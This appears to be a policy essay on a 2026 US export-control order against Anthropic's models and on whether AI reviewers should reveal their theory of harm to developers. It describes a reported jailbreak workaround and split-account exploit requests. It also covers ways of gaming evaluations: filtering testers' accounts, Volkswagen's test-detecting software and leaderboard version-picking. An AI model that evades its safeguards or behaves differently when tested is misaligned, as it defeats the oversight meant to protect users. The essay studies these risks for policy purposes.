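Two news agencies saw the letter of 12 June and reported it differently. Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), states that Lutnick gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary. The Reuters report in Dawn states that he acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

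Both can be right. According to Mayer Brown, one of the letter's two legal grounds is a rule that lets Commerce demand a license when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to such users. Lutnick could hardly invoke that rule without naming the risk it covers. He gave Anthropic two parts of a theory of harm, the risk area and the actor. Anthropic still did not know how a foreign intelligence service would get access, what the service could do with these models that it couldn't do with others, or which safeguard officials thought would fail. A company can only offer general assurances in response to a concern stated so broadly.

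This was easy to do because Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes as a way to impose a license requirement at once, with no public notice or comment. Commerce had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick when officials had first raised their concern with the developer, and whether they had given it the factual basis for the concern and a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

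### The way round the safeguards

The Amazon finding is the best documented of the possible reasons. In a post that Rozenshtein quotes, David Sacks, a White House adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the administration's more detailed claim that the workaround opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites a White House official who said that officials also ran the findings past the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof".

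Anthropic thought the finding was minor. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared the Amazon report, told Axios that the researchers had asked ordinary questions that a defender would ask.

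If Anthropic's comparison is correct, the tasks in the Amazon report were easy, and the same method might or might not work on harder ones. Anthropic maintained that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, while officials evidently believed that it did.

A test could have resolved this disagreement. Testers could take tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do, apply the workaround, and count how many Fable completes. If officials had told Anthropic that they thought the workaround unlocked Mythos-level attacks, the company could have started that test the same day, and CAISI could have repeated it. Anthropic could also have looked for other people using the technique, because it kept Fable customers' data for 30 days and the model had been public for only three days.

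Anthropic knew more about this concern than its complaint suggests. Amazon had already told it about the workaround, and by Friday evening the company had reviewed a report that it correctly believed had prompted the order. It had a good idea of the path to harm, but it did not know how officials had interpreted the report or how serious a workaround had to be before they would act.

The lack of a threshold may have mattered more than the lack of a path. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued on the calls that the workaround was narrow, but that could not persuade officials who thought even a narrow one was bad enough. Anthropic later wrote that the industry had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity and governments had no agreed standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale with four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to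 what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first, but Anthropic also called it relatively simple, which could raise its score on effort. With such a scale, the two sides could at least have identified where they disagreed.

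After going through the evidence with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure covers only one technique, so it does not show how well Fable would resist other techniques.

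### The suspected Chinese access

A day after the order, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a different reason. A person familiar with the matter said the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it got in or how the White House knew. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

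One unnamed source is weak evidence, but the account fits Lutnick's letter better than the Amazon finding does. Lutnick wrote about foreign military intelligence, and he restricted Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards doesn't obviously justify restricting Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately released with fewer safeguards to organizations it trusted.

There had also been friction over who those organizations were. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the administration approved a list of 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* reports that Anthropic took several days to supply the new names. One of the added organizations was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China.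 Other reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

If officials had named this concern, Anthropic could have offered different facts. It could have explained how it vetted the extra 50 organizations and where their requests came from. It could have checked whether any account was sending the large volumes of questions needed for distillation, which means training a copy of a model on the original's answers. The remedy would have been to close accounts and stop adding partners without approval. The new classifier on Fable would do nothing about a hostile customer of Mythos 5.

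The government had already obtained one repair of this kind. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that several weeks earlier officials had asked the company to cut off a global telecommunications company, and that it quickly did. Officials had to name the customer, but they did not necessarily have to reveal how they knew about it or what they feared it would do. A specific request can therefore sometimes replace a disclosed theory, provided the government is right about the remedy, since the developer can't point out mistakes in reasoning it hasn't heard.

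### Doubts about the company

Some officials were as worried about Anthropic's attitude as about the model. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business. Multiple sources told the outlet that the government had made clear that Fable would be the first test case for Executive Order 14409, signed a week before the launch. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Sacks said that Amodei refused to fix it. Officials recalled in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model.

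A source close to the company denied most of this to Fox Business. The source said Anthropic's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, received no details on the first call and never refused to fix anything.

The officials can reasonably complain that Anthropic did not need the government's full reasoning to take a precaution. Anthropic had said for months that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, and Amazon had told it about the workaround. It might, for instance, have offered to send a wider range of coding requests to an older model over the weekend while its staff investigated. Many customers would have accepted that more readily than losing Fable altogether.

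But 90 minutes is too short to train and test a new filter. Nobody had described the threat the company was asked to remove, so it could only withdraw everything or argue. Officials who were already sure of the danger may well have taken its arguments and requests for details as refusal. Both sides could then have given honest but incompatible accounts of the same calls.

This was also the easiest concern for officials to disclose, because it involved no secrets and would not have helped attackers. They could have told Anthropic that they doubted it would act, and asked for an interim limit and a date for the repair. On 30 June Anthropic announced a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock and promised to notify officials quickly of significant ones, both of which it could have offered on 12 June.

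Better explanations might still not have prevented the order. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order, but Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Given this hostility, nobody can attribute the breakdown to missing reasons alone.

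### Acting first and explaining later

The government has a serious argument for speed. Fable was on public sale, so someone could use the workaround while discussions continued. A suspension can be reversed more easily than a data theft. The developer loses money once it switches a model off, so it has a motive to prolong the discussions. Writing the reasons down also takes time and creates a document that could leak.

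This argument justifies waiting hours, or perhaps days, to explain the decision to the developer, but not much longer, because Anthropic already had the Amazon report and a page on why officials found it alarming would have taught attackers little. The government seems to have explained itself to Anthropic after acting. The company's staff met officials almost every day, and those talks led to the repair.

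Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary whose bureau administers export controls, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that another part of the department handled assessments, and cited CAISI. He also said that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

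Kessler's answer weakens the argument that the government was too rushed to give its reasons. If the government had finished its evaluation before 12 June, officials could have summarized it for Anthropic in an afternoon. If they put it together in the day after Jassy's call, they had little time to check whether weaker models could do the same things, which a developer can often tell them quickly. Kessler's account is also hard to reconcile with the praise that Anthropic says CAISI gave the original safeguards, unless the government was mainly worried about something else. Publishing even a short summary of the evaluation would clear this up.

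People outside the talks learned much less. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick cited "significant progress" and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards", but did not elaborate (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). When he lifted the controls, he wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (reproduced in Republic World, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). Another developer could not tell from either statement what had made the models unacceptable on 12 June and acceptable by the end of the month.

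Some of the harm fell on customers and allies. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*). French politicians took the shutdown as a reason not to depend on American AI. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to be lifted, and a customer with employees in Canada sued. An explanation would have let these people judge whether another shutdown was likely, though it would not have kept the models online.

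The effect on other developers' candor is harder to judge. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Nolan that the directive could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Anthropic, however, promised in its June post to give government testers expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work with the testers, and set aside computing power for government research. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the dissemination of models if developers did not follow the path in the executive order.

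A threat may well be enough to get officials early access to a model, because they can see whether they have received it. A threat is less likely to make an engineer volunteer an awkward fact, such as the stolen logins in the ransomware example. Officials wouldn't know that the engineer had kept quiet, so Anthropic's new commitments can't show whether Murphy was right.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI's announcement, which Mayer Brown quotes without naming the company, said that it had previewed the models' abilities to the government and that the government had asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and the strongest path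 to broader availability in the coming weeks.

The staged release of GPT-5.6 went far more smoothly. The public had to wait for the model, but nobody had built work around it and then suddenly lost access. OpenAI could plan its launch around the government's request instead of withdrawing a model it had already released.

Anthropic had also shown its model to the government before release and had announced the date, so the preview is unlikely to explain why OpenAI's case went differently. The clearer difference is that officials told OpenAI what they wanted before the launch. With Fable 5, they may not have had a concern to share until Amazon's researchers found the workaround two days after release. If so, disclosing a theory of harm before the review could not have helped, because the reviewers had not yet thought of the danger.

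OpenAI had also just watched a competitor lose its best models for two weeks, so it had a strong reason to agree whether or not officials explained themselves. Its announcement described the government's request but gave no theory of harm behind it. Officials may have supplied one privately, which would have given OpenAI a chance to correct it. Otherwise, the company accepted a limit on its release without being able to check whether the limit addressed a real danger.

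## How advance notice changes what the developer fixes

If the reviewer describes the ransomware gang and its dozen accounts to the developer three weeks before testing starts, the engineers will probably try to guard against that scenario before the testers arrive.

The developer might link accounts by payment details, working hours and the software they ask about, so that staff catch the gang whether it uses twelve accounts in a day or forty in a month. That would be a real repair, because it closes the path to harm. The developer might instead train the filter to recognize exploit code split into debugging requests. This narrow repair would stop the plan the reviewer described, but not a gang that presents the pieces as homework. Or the developer might tell the fraud team to watch accounts opened from government networks more closely until the review ends. This is gaming, since it improves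 the test result without making the hospitals safer.

If the testers try only the attack in the reviewer's written theory, they could get the same clean result in all three cases. People who would keep the theory secret worry most that the developer will fix what it expects the testers to examine, and that the reviewer will take the result as evidence about everything else.

A developer may make a narrow repair in good faith. Engineers with three weeks may have no time for anything better, and stopping one version of an attack still helps. Notice can also lead to either a narrow or a broad repair. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic trained a classifier against one reported technique, but when government testers found a weakness in its safeguards in 2025, it restructured them to address the whole class of weakness.

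### Ten paths and three tests

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, the economist Edward Lazear (2006) studied a similar choice in schools, asking when it is better to tell pupils exactly what a high-stakes exam will cover. He compared pupils to drivers on roads where police can watch only a few stretches. If the police announce which stretches they are watching, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If the police keep the locations secret, drivers slow down everywhere, provided the chance and size of a fine are enough to deter them. Otherwise they speed everywhere.

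The same reasoning applies to AI models. In an example with invented numbers, a model has ten paths to harm and the reviewer has time to test three. Fixing a path costs the developer 2, and each unfixed path the reviewer finds costs it 5 in delay and bad publicity. In the first version of the example, the developer knows all ten paths and cares only about its own costs.

If the reviewer chooses three of the ten paths at random and keeps them secret, each path has a 30% chance of being tested. The developer's expected loss from leaving a weakness in place is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which is less than the cost of repairing it, so the developer repairs nothing. If the reviewer announces the three paths, the developer is certain to lose 5 for each one it leaves unrepaired, so it repairs those three and ignores the other seven.

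If the penalty rises to 10 and the regulator keeps its theory secret, the expected penalty for leaving a path unrepaired is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the developer repairs all ten. It still repairs only three if the regulator announces the theory.

Secrecy leads to repairs when the penalty multiplied by the chance of a test exceeds the cost of a repair. Here the penalty has to be more than 2 / 0.3, or about 6.7. Announcement does better when the penalty is between 2 and 6.7, and below 2 neither policy produces any repairs. With thirty paths instead of ten, the chance of a test falls to 10%, so under secrecy the penalty has to be more than 20. A reviewer with few staff and weak sanctions may therefore get more repairs by announcing the tests.

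Where AI developers stand on this scale is unclear. American reviewers have at most 30 days under the executive order and cannot force developers to make fixes, which suggests a low penalty. But Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, and other companies may now expect a dispute with the government to be very expensive.

Lazear concluded that exact requirements suit pupils who find learning hard, because incentives affect them only when concentrated. More able pupils do better with a vaguer standard. By analogy, a small developer that finds repairs expensive might need to know what the reviewer will test, while the reviewer could leave a large developer to guess.

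The same principle can apply when one repair is expensive. Say the penalty is 10 and one of the ten paths costs 6 to close. If the reviewer keeps its tests secret, the developer repairs the other nine paths but leaves that one, because its expected penalty is only 3. The reviewer could instead announce that it will test the expensive path and two of the other nine, chosen at random. The developer would then repair all ten. It would repair the expensive path to avoid a certain penalty of 10, and the others because each has a two-in-nine chance of being tested and therefore an expected penalty of 2.2.

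### What the example leaves out

Counting repairs treats every path as equally dangerous. If three paths would each cause harm of 20 and the other seven would each cause harm of 1, announcing the three worst would lead the developer to remove 60 of the 67 units of harm. The case for announcement is therefore much stronger when the reviewer is good at picking the worst paths. A reviewer who picks badly may get three repairs that remove only 3 units.

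In the example so far, the developer can pay the penalty and leave the weakness in place. If it instead has to repair whatever the testers find before releasing the model, being caught costs 5 plus 2 for the repair, or 7. The expected cost of leaving a weakness in place is then 0.3 × 7 = 2.1, slightly more than the cost of repairing it in advance, so the developer makes ten repairs even with secret tests and the lower penalty. A reviewer who can insist on repairs therefore has less need to announce the tests.

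Many developers also care about safety for its own sake, or worry that misuse of their model could lead to lawsuits or damage their reputation. We can represent this as a value the developer places on each repair, whether or not anyone tests for the weakness. The table shows how many of the ten paths the developer repairs before testing.

| Value the developer places on each repair | Penalty 5, tests secret | Penalty 5, tests announced | Penalty 10, tests secret | Penalty 10, tests announced |
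|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If a developer cares a little about preventing harm, a small chance of a penalty may be enough to persuade it to repair everything, which makes keeping the theory of harm secret more attractive. A developer that cares enough to pay for the repairs anyway does not need the threat of a penalty, so the reviewer's main concern is whether the developer knows about the paths to harm.

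Real developers won't know every path to harm. Suppose there are ten, and a conscientious developer knows eight while the reviewer has thought of one of the other two. The developer will fix eight if the reviewer keeps its theory secret and nine if the reviewer names that path. Without notice, the developer might still learn of the ninth from the review's findings, but only if the testers choose that path and succeed, and by then it may have little time before release. Notice is therefore especially useful when the government knows something from intelligence that the developer could not have worked out.

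High penalties also make cheating more worthwhile. Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* describes research by Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt on American teachers. As the incentives for high scores increased, unscrupulous teachers were more likely to alter pupils' answer sheets, or to get an exam early and teach the answers. In the ten-path example, a developer that knew the details of a test might be able to pass it with a sham repair costing 0.5. If so, it would make no real repairs to the announced paths at either penalty.

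### When secrecy makes developers too cautious

Lazear's example concerns weaknesses that a reviewer always wants repaired. But some features of a model are risky and still worth having, such as a tool that finds flaws in programs so that their owners can fix them. A developer that cannot predict how the reviewer will judge such a tool may drop it even if its safeguards are good.

In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2020) analyze this problem for banks. In their game, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. It knows how the risky asset would perform in a crisis, while the regulator has only an imperfect estimate from its own model. The bank always prefers the risky asset, but society benefits only if the asset is good enough. The bank passes the regulator's test if the estimate is above a pass mark that the bank knows in advance. The regulator decides whether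 to reveal the estimate before the bank invests.

If the regulator reveals a passing estimate, the bank buys the asset even when it knows the estimate is too generous. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to weigh the gain from passing, *u*, against the cost of failing, *c*. With a probability *p* of passing, it invests only if

*p* × *u* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *c*.

Suppose two AI developers would each gain 4 from releasing a flaw-finding tool and lose 6 if the reviewer rejected it, so each needs at least a 60% chance of passing to justify release. The first has sound safeguards but puts its chance at only 50%, because the reviewer's test is crude. The second has weak safeguards and puts its chance at 15%. If the reviewer tells them nothing, neither releases the tool, and the public loses a useful product. If the reviewer tells both that they will pass, both release it, including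 the one with weak safeguards.

The reviewer could keep the test secret and make it easier. Suppose this raises the first developer's chance of passing to 70% and the second's to 30%. Then only the developer with sound safeguards goes ahead. Leitner and Williams proved that, in their game, secrecy always beats full disclosure if the regulator can set the pass mark freely.

That result can change if the regulator must use one pass mark for very different companies. Suppose the second developer has little to lose from rejection and loses only 1 if it fails. It then needs only a 20% chance of passing to make release worthwhile. The easier test that led the sound developer to release its tool would also lead this one, with its 30% chance, to release its own. Leitner and Williams found that full disclosure is better than secrecy when companies differ enough and must share one pass mark.

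The regulator could also reveal only part of what it knows. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a summary by Leitner and Williams, describes a regulator that promises to tell the bank whenever the regulator's model puts a particularly high value on an asset. A bank that hears nothing infers that the value is lower and becomes more careful. But a bank that gets the good news may invest too freely. In the published version, Leitner and Williams (2023) write that some disclosure may be best even with a flexible pass mark if banks have a high appetite for risk or if a bank that runs short of capital does society little harm.

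These results depend on the regulator committing in advance to what it will reveal and when it will fail a bank. They also assume the bank knows the risk better than the regulator does, but an AI developer may not know how well its safeguards would stand up to a determined gang.

The bank in the game can choose between assets but cannot make the risky one safer, whereas AI engineers can often repair a safeguard. The game is therefore better evidence about which features a developer will release than about what it will fix. The bank also knows the pass mark even when the test is secret, so the argument for hiding the test does not support hiding the pass mark.

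### The Federal Reserve publishes its models

American banks have argued with the Federal Reserve about the same choice for years. In its annual stress test, the Fed estimates how much each large bank would lose in an imaginary recession. It uses the result to set part of the bank's capital requirement, the minimum amount of shareholders' money the bank must have to absorb losses.

Until 2018 the Fed described its stress-test models only in broad terms. In 2019 it began giving more detail on some equations and showing how the models worked on hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still did not reveal them fully. Leitner and Williams quote Daniel Tarullo, a former Fed governor, who warned in 2016 that with full disclosure banks would take risks that the test measured badly. Banks complained that they could prepare as well as possible and still fail unexpectedly.

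Business groups sued the Federal Reserve in 2024 over the secrecy of its stress-test models. Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability* reports that they claimed the secrecy violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. On 24 October 2025 the Fed's Board voted 6–1 to propose publishing the models and inviting comment. According to a Federal Reserve memo (2025), the documentation would generally include the equations, variables and coefficients, the assumptions and limitations of each model, the reasons for the choices and the alternatives.

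A statement of support published by the Federal Reserve (2025) argued that openness would "instill confidence in the fairness of the stress test" and let the public help improve the models. Schroeder (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon* that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's top regulatory official, called the old framework opaque and unnecessarily unpredictable. She also wanted examiners and banks to discuss the results of their separate stress tests, and saw "tremendous value in comparing notes".

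Michael Barr, the one governor who voted no, predicted in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that banks would use the details to game the test. He expected them to move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. If many banks bought the same assets, the whole system could become more fragile. He also expected banks to make temporary changes to look safer on the day of the test, such as adding hedges that they could not realistically maintain in a crisis.

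Some of Barr's objections don't depend on gaming. He thought banks would study the Fed's models and neglect their own, leaving fewer people looking for dangers that the Fed had missed. He expected annual public comment to make the models slow to change. He also expected banks to complain about assumptions that raised their capital requirements and ignore those that lowered them. Finally, he argued that the Fed could not make the models secret again if publishing them turned out to be a mistake.

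Barr calculated that the proposed credit, market and operational risk models would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. That increase comes from changes to the models, not from banks gaming them. According to Barr, the Fed acknowledged that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate by how much.

In February 2026 the Board kept existing capital buffers in place until 2027 while it worked on the new system. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, objected that outdated requirements were an early sign of the stagnation he had predicted. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Board adopted the final rules on 30 September, again by 6–1.

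The Fed will now ask for public comment every year on its scenarios and on any material changes to its models. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*, a Brazilian report, adds that the Fed will average each bank's two latest results from 2028. The Fed expects the changes to halve the year-to-year swings in capital requirements without materially changing the total. Nobody can yet tell whether banks will game the new test, because its results do not yet determine their capital requirements.

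Barr had proposed another way to reduce gaming, which was to separate banks' capital levels from their test results (Bloomberg, *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test*, 2025). Christopher Appel of Better Markets, an advocacy group that favors stricter financial regulation, made a similar suggestion after the final vote. He says in 鲍's Chinese-language report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, that the Fed should use the test flexibly to find weaknesses, challenge banks' assumptions and get problems corrected. A bank has less reason to game a test that does not set its capital. But in the ten-path example, a developer with no concern for safety repairs nothing unless a bad result has consequences for it, so officials would still need a way to require repairs.

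Barr's point about neglected risk management may be more relevant to an AI reviewer than his point about gaming. A bank with the Fed's coefficients can calculate which assets will look safer than they are. A developer that has heard the government is worried about a ransomware gang has less precise information, but it might still move its red team to that threat from the dangers its own staff were worried about.

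### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

Volkswagen exploited a test whose conditions were public. US regulators measured diesel exhaust in a laboratory, where the car stood on rollers and followed a fixed sequence of speeds. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of 18 September 2015, the company's software detected the test by monitoring the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the official test, the software ran the emissions controls fully, and at other times it made them less effective.

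The cars met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times that limit on the road. The notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen soon admitted that about 11 million worldwide had the software.

Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by fitting three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and driving them on ordinary roads (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). One Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times. The third car, from a different manufacturer, generally stayed within the limit.

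Volkswagen blamed technical problems and began a recall in December 2014 to fix them, but California's regulators retested the cars and found only limited improvement. The company admitted what it had done only after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation.

Carmakers had known for decades that regulators cared about nitrogen oxides, and keeping this secret would have achieved nothing. To cheat on the emissions test, Volkswagen needed to know how a car could detect that it was being tested. Measurements taken on the road exposed the cheating because Volkswagen's engineers could not make the software recognize every journey as a test. Similarly, an AI developer that knew which accounts the testers were using could apply a stricter filter to those accounts than to everyone else's.

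### Many attempts at an AI leaderboard

A developer can also get a misleadingly good result by taking a test many times. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors ask a question, compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score and rank the models, and companies advertise high rankings.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few large companies could privately test many versions of a model on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and publish only the best score. It identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4.

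A company that entered many versions of a model and reported only the best score would benefit from chance alone. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, the scores differed by 17 points. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the study's simulations and some of its figures. It said that any advantage from picking a lucky version was small and would disappear as new visitors voted. New votes should correct for luck, but they won't correct for a model that a company has tuned to please the site's visitors. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in April 2025 ranked second. When the site added the version that Meta had released, it ranked 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should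 have made it clearer that it had customized the first version, and that it was updating its policies.

A government review could create the same opportunity if testers report a score after every change to the model. In a month, the engineers could try dozens of versions and keep whichever passed. The UK AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 also took place in rounds, but OpenAI received descriptions of weaknesses that its engineers could investigate. A score alone gives engineers less help in fixing a weakness and still lets them choose a version that passed by luck.

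Test material can also get into a model's training data without anyone trying to cheat. People copy published questions and answers onto websites, and developers collect text from those websites to train the next model. If testers type their prompts into a developer's ordinary service, the developer may log the prompts and later use them for training.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect by writing more than 1,000 new problems in the style of a popular public test. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, although many of the most advanced models showed little sign of the effect. Models that could more easily reproduce the old problems tended to have a larger drop in accuracy, which suggests they had partly memorized those problems.

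### Naming a concern without giving away the test

Supporters of sharing can reply that companies in these cases get much more information than a named concern. Volkswagen knew the test conditions, and companies on Chatbot Arena could see their scores and try again. The Fed is publishing the formulas it uses to calculate results. A reviewer could describe the ransomware gang without revealing the ten programs, the prompts, the testers' accounts or the scoring.

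The reply works well when the concern is broad. "Cyber misuse", for example, covers too many possible attacks for a developer to prepare for each one separately. The reply is weaker when the concern is specific enough for the developer to guess the test. A developer who hears that a gang may split an attack over a dozen accounts will expect the testers to do the same.

The effect of advance notice depends on how many different tests the concern allows. Suppose the engineers can block one version of the attack at a cost of 1, or build a system that catches every version for 20. If they can think of only five plausible versions, they will save money by blocking those five. But if the testers could choose from a hundred, the system that catches every version is much cheaper. A reviewer can therefore disclose the theory of harm more safely when the tests can vary the number of accounts, the timing,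 the disguise and the kind of software under attack.

Some concerns can be tested in only a few ways. If the reviewer fears that a model will explain one difficult step in making a particular toxin, the obvious test is to ask about that step. Disclosing this concern reveals much of the test, even if the reviewer never shows the developer a question. The developer can then do well on simple versions of the test by blocking the toxin's name and a few synonyms. The reviewer may do better to disclose only the risk area until the first round of testing is over, or to use held-out tests on related steps.

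The reply also doesn't answer Lazear's point. In his argument, the police tell drivers only which roads they will watch, not what the patrol cars look like or how the radar works. A developer that hears one concern may likewise conclude that the testers will ignore the rest. Even an honest company with time for four repairs before release may use three on the government's list and postpone problems that its own staff consider worse.

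Naming one concern is less likely to have this effect if the reviewer says that the testers will also look elsewhere and then has them do so. With a penalty of 10 in the ten-path example, two unannounced tests were enough to keep the developer working on the other nine paths. With a penalty of 5, they would not have been enough, because a two-in-nine chance of losing 5 is an expected loss of only about 1.1. A reviewer in that position has to choose between a few certain repairs and the hope that the developer cares enough about safety to make the others anyway.

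## How discussing the theory can bias or capture the reviewer

A developer that hears the reviewer's theory can argue against it as well as change the model. In the ransomware example, the engineers might say that their staff compare accounts every day, and the reviewer might drop the theory. If the engineers are right, this is the benefit that supporters of sharing hoped for. But the reviewer might also drop a sound theory because the engineers seem competent, because arguing would make the next three weeks awkward, or because nobody on the review team has time to check the developer's figures.

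In serious cases, this bias amounts to regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the interests or adopt the outlook of the companies it regulates, with or without improper intent. The traditional explanation for capture is that companies win officials over with money or the promise of a job, which they can do without knowing the regulator's theory of harm. Discussing the theory early is more likely to affect a reviewer through dependence on the developer, a shared outlook, or the volume of technical argument.

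### Dependence, shared outlook and overload

Reviewers depend on the developer for the model and often for help in understanding it. In a voluntary system, the developer can decline to provide its next model, so a reviewer who expects to need that model may choose a milder theory or accept a weak answer. This pressure exists even if the reviewer never reveals the theory, but disclosure lets the developer apply it more precisely. A developer that knows which theory threatens its release can delay the account logs needed to test that theory and supply everything else promptly. Without that knowledge, it would have to obstruct more of the review, and the reviewer would be more likely to notice.

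Repeated contact can also lead reviewers to see things as the developer does. Engstrom (2013) describes newer theories of "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which an industry somehow convinces its regulators to think like it. Reviewers and developers can be in close contact even if the theory isn't disclosed. In 2025, OpenAI's staff met UK AISI's roughly once a week, and Anthropic was in daily contact with its government testers at critical points. Disclosure mainly changes what they discuss. If they discuss the theory, the reviewer may gradually adopt the developer's sense of which attacks are realistic, even though the government wanted a second opinion on that.

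Overload is the risk that disclosure does most to create, since a developer can't rebut a theory it hasn't heard. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how companies can gain control of a decision by giving officials far more information than they can handle. Wagner studied American agencies that write regulations, especially on pollution and toxic substances. Their staff face a stream of letters, calls, meetings and technical comments, and a company can wear them down without convincing them. Wagner calls this "information capture" and argues that it can affect even officials determined to resist it, and that it can happen when the company isn't trying to manipulate anyone.

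Suppose the reviewer describes the split-account attack on the third day of a 30-day review, and the developer replies with 600 pages about its fraud systems. At 20 pages an hour, one person needs 30 hours just to read them, before checking anything. The length of the reply doesn't show bad faith, because an honest engineer trying to be thorough might have sent the same pages.

Officials in a voluntary AI review can limit what they read more easily than the officials Wagner describes. American law requires an agency writing a regulation to consider every comment it receives, and companies can threaten to sue if it doesn't. AI reviewers could ask for a ten-page reply and refuse to read more, much as appeal courts limit the length of lawyers' briefs. But they also have less help, because nobody in a closed model review speaks for the hospitals at any stage. Environmental groups can at least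 begin by contesting what a chemical company says, though Wagner finds that the cost of keeping up often drives them out.

### The value of a meeting

Reviewers who lose their independence could abandon correct theories. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers form 100 working theories, of which 30 are right. After hearing the theories, developers talk the reviewers out of 80% of the 70 wrong ones and 30% of the 30 right ones. The reviewers abandon 56 wrong theories and 9 right ones, so about 14% of the 65 abandoned theories were right.

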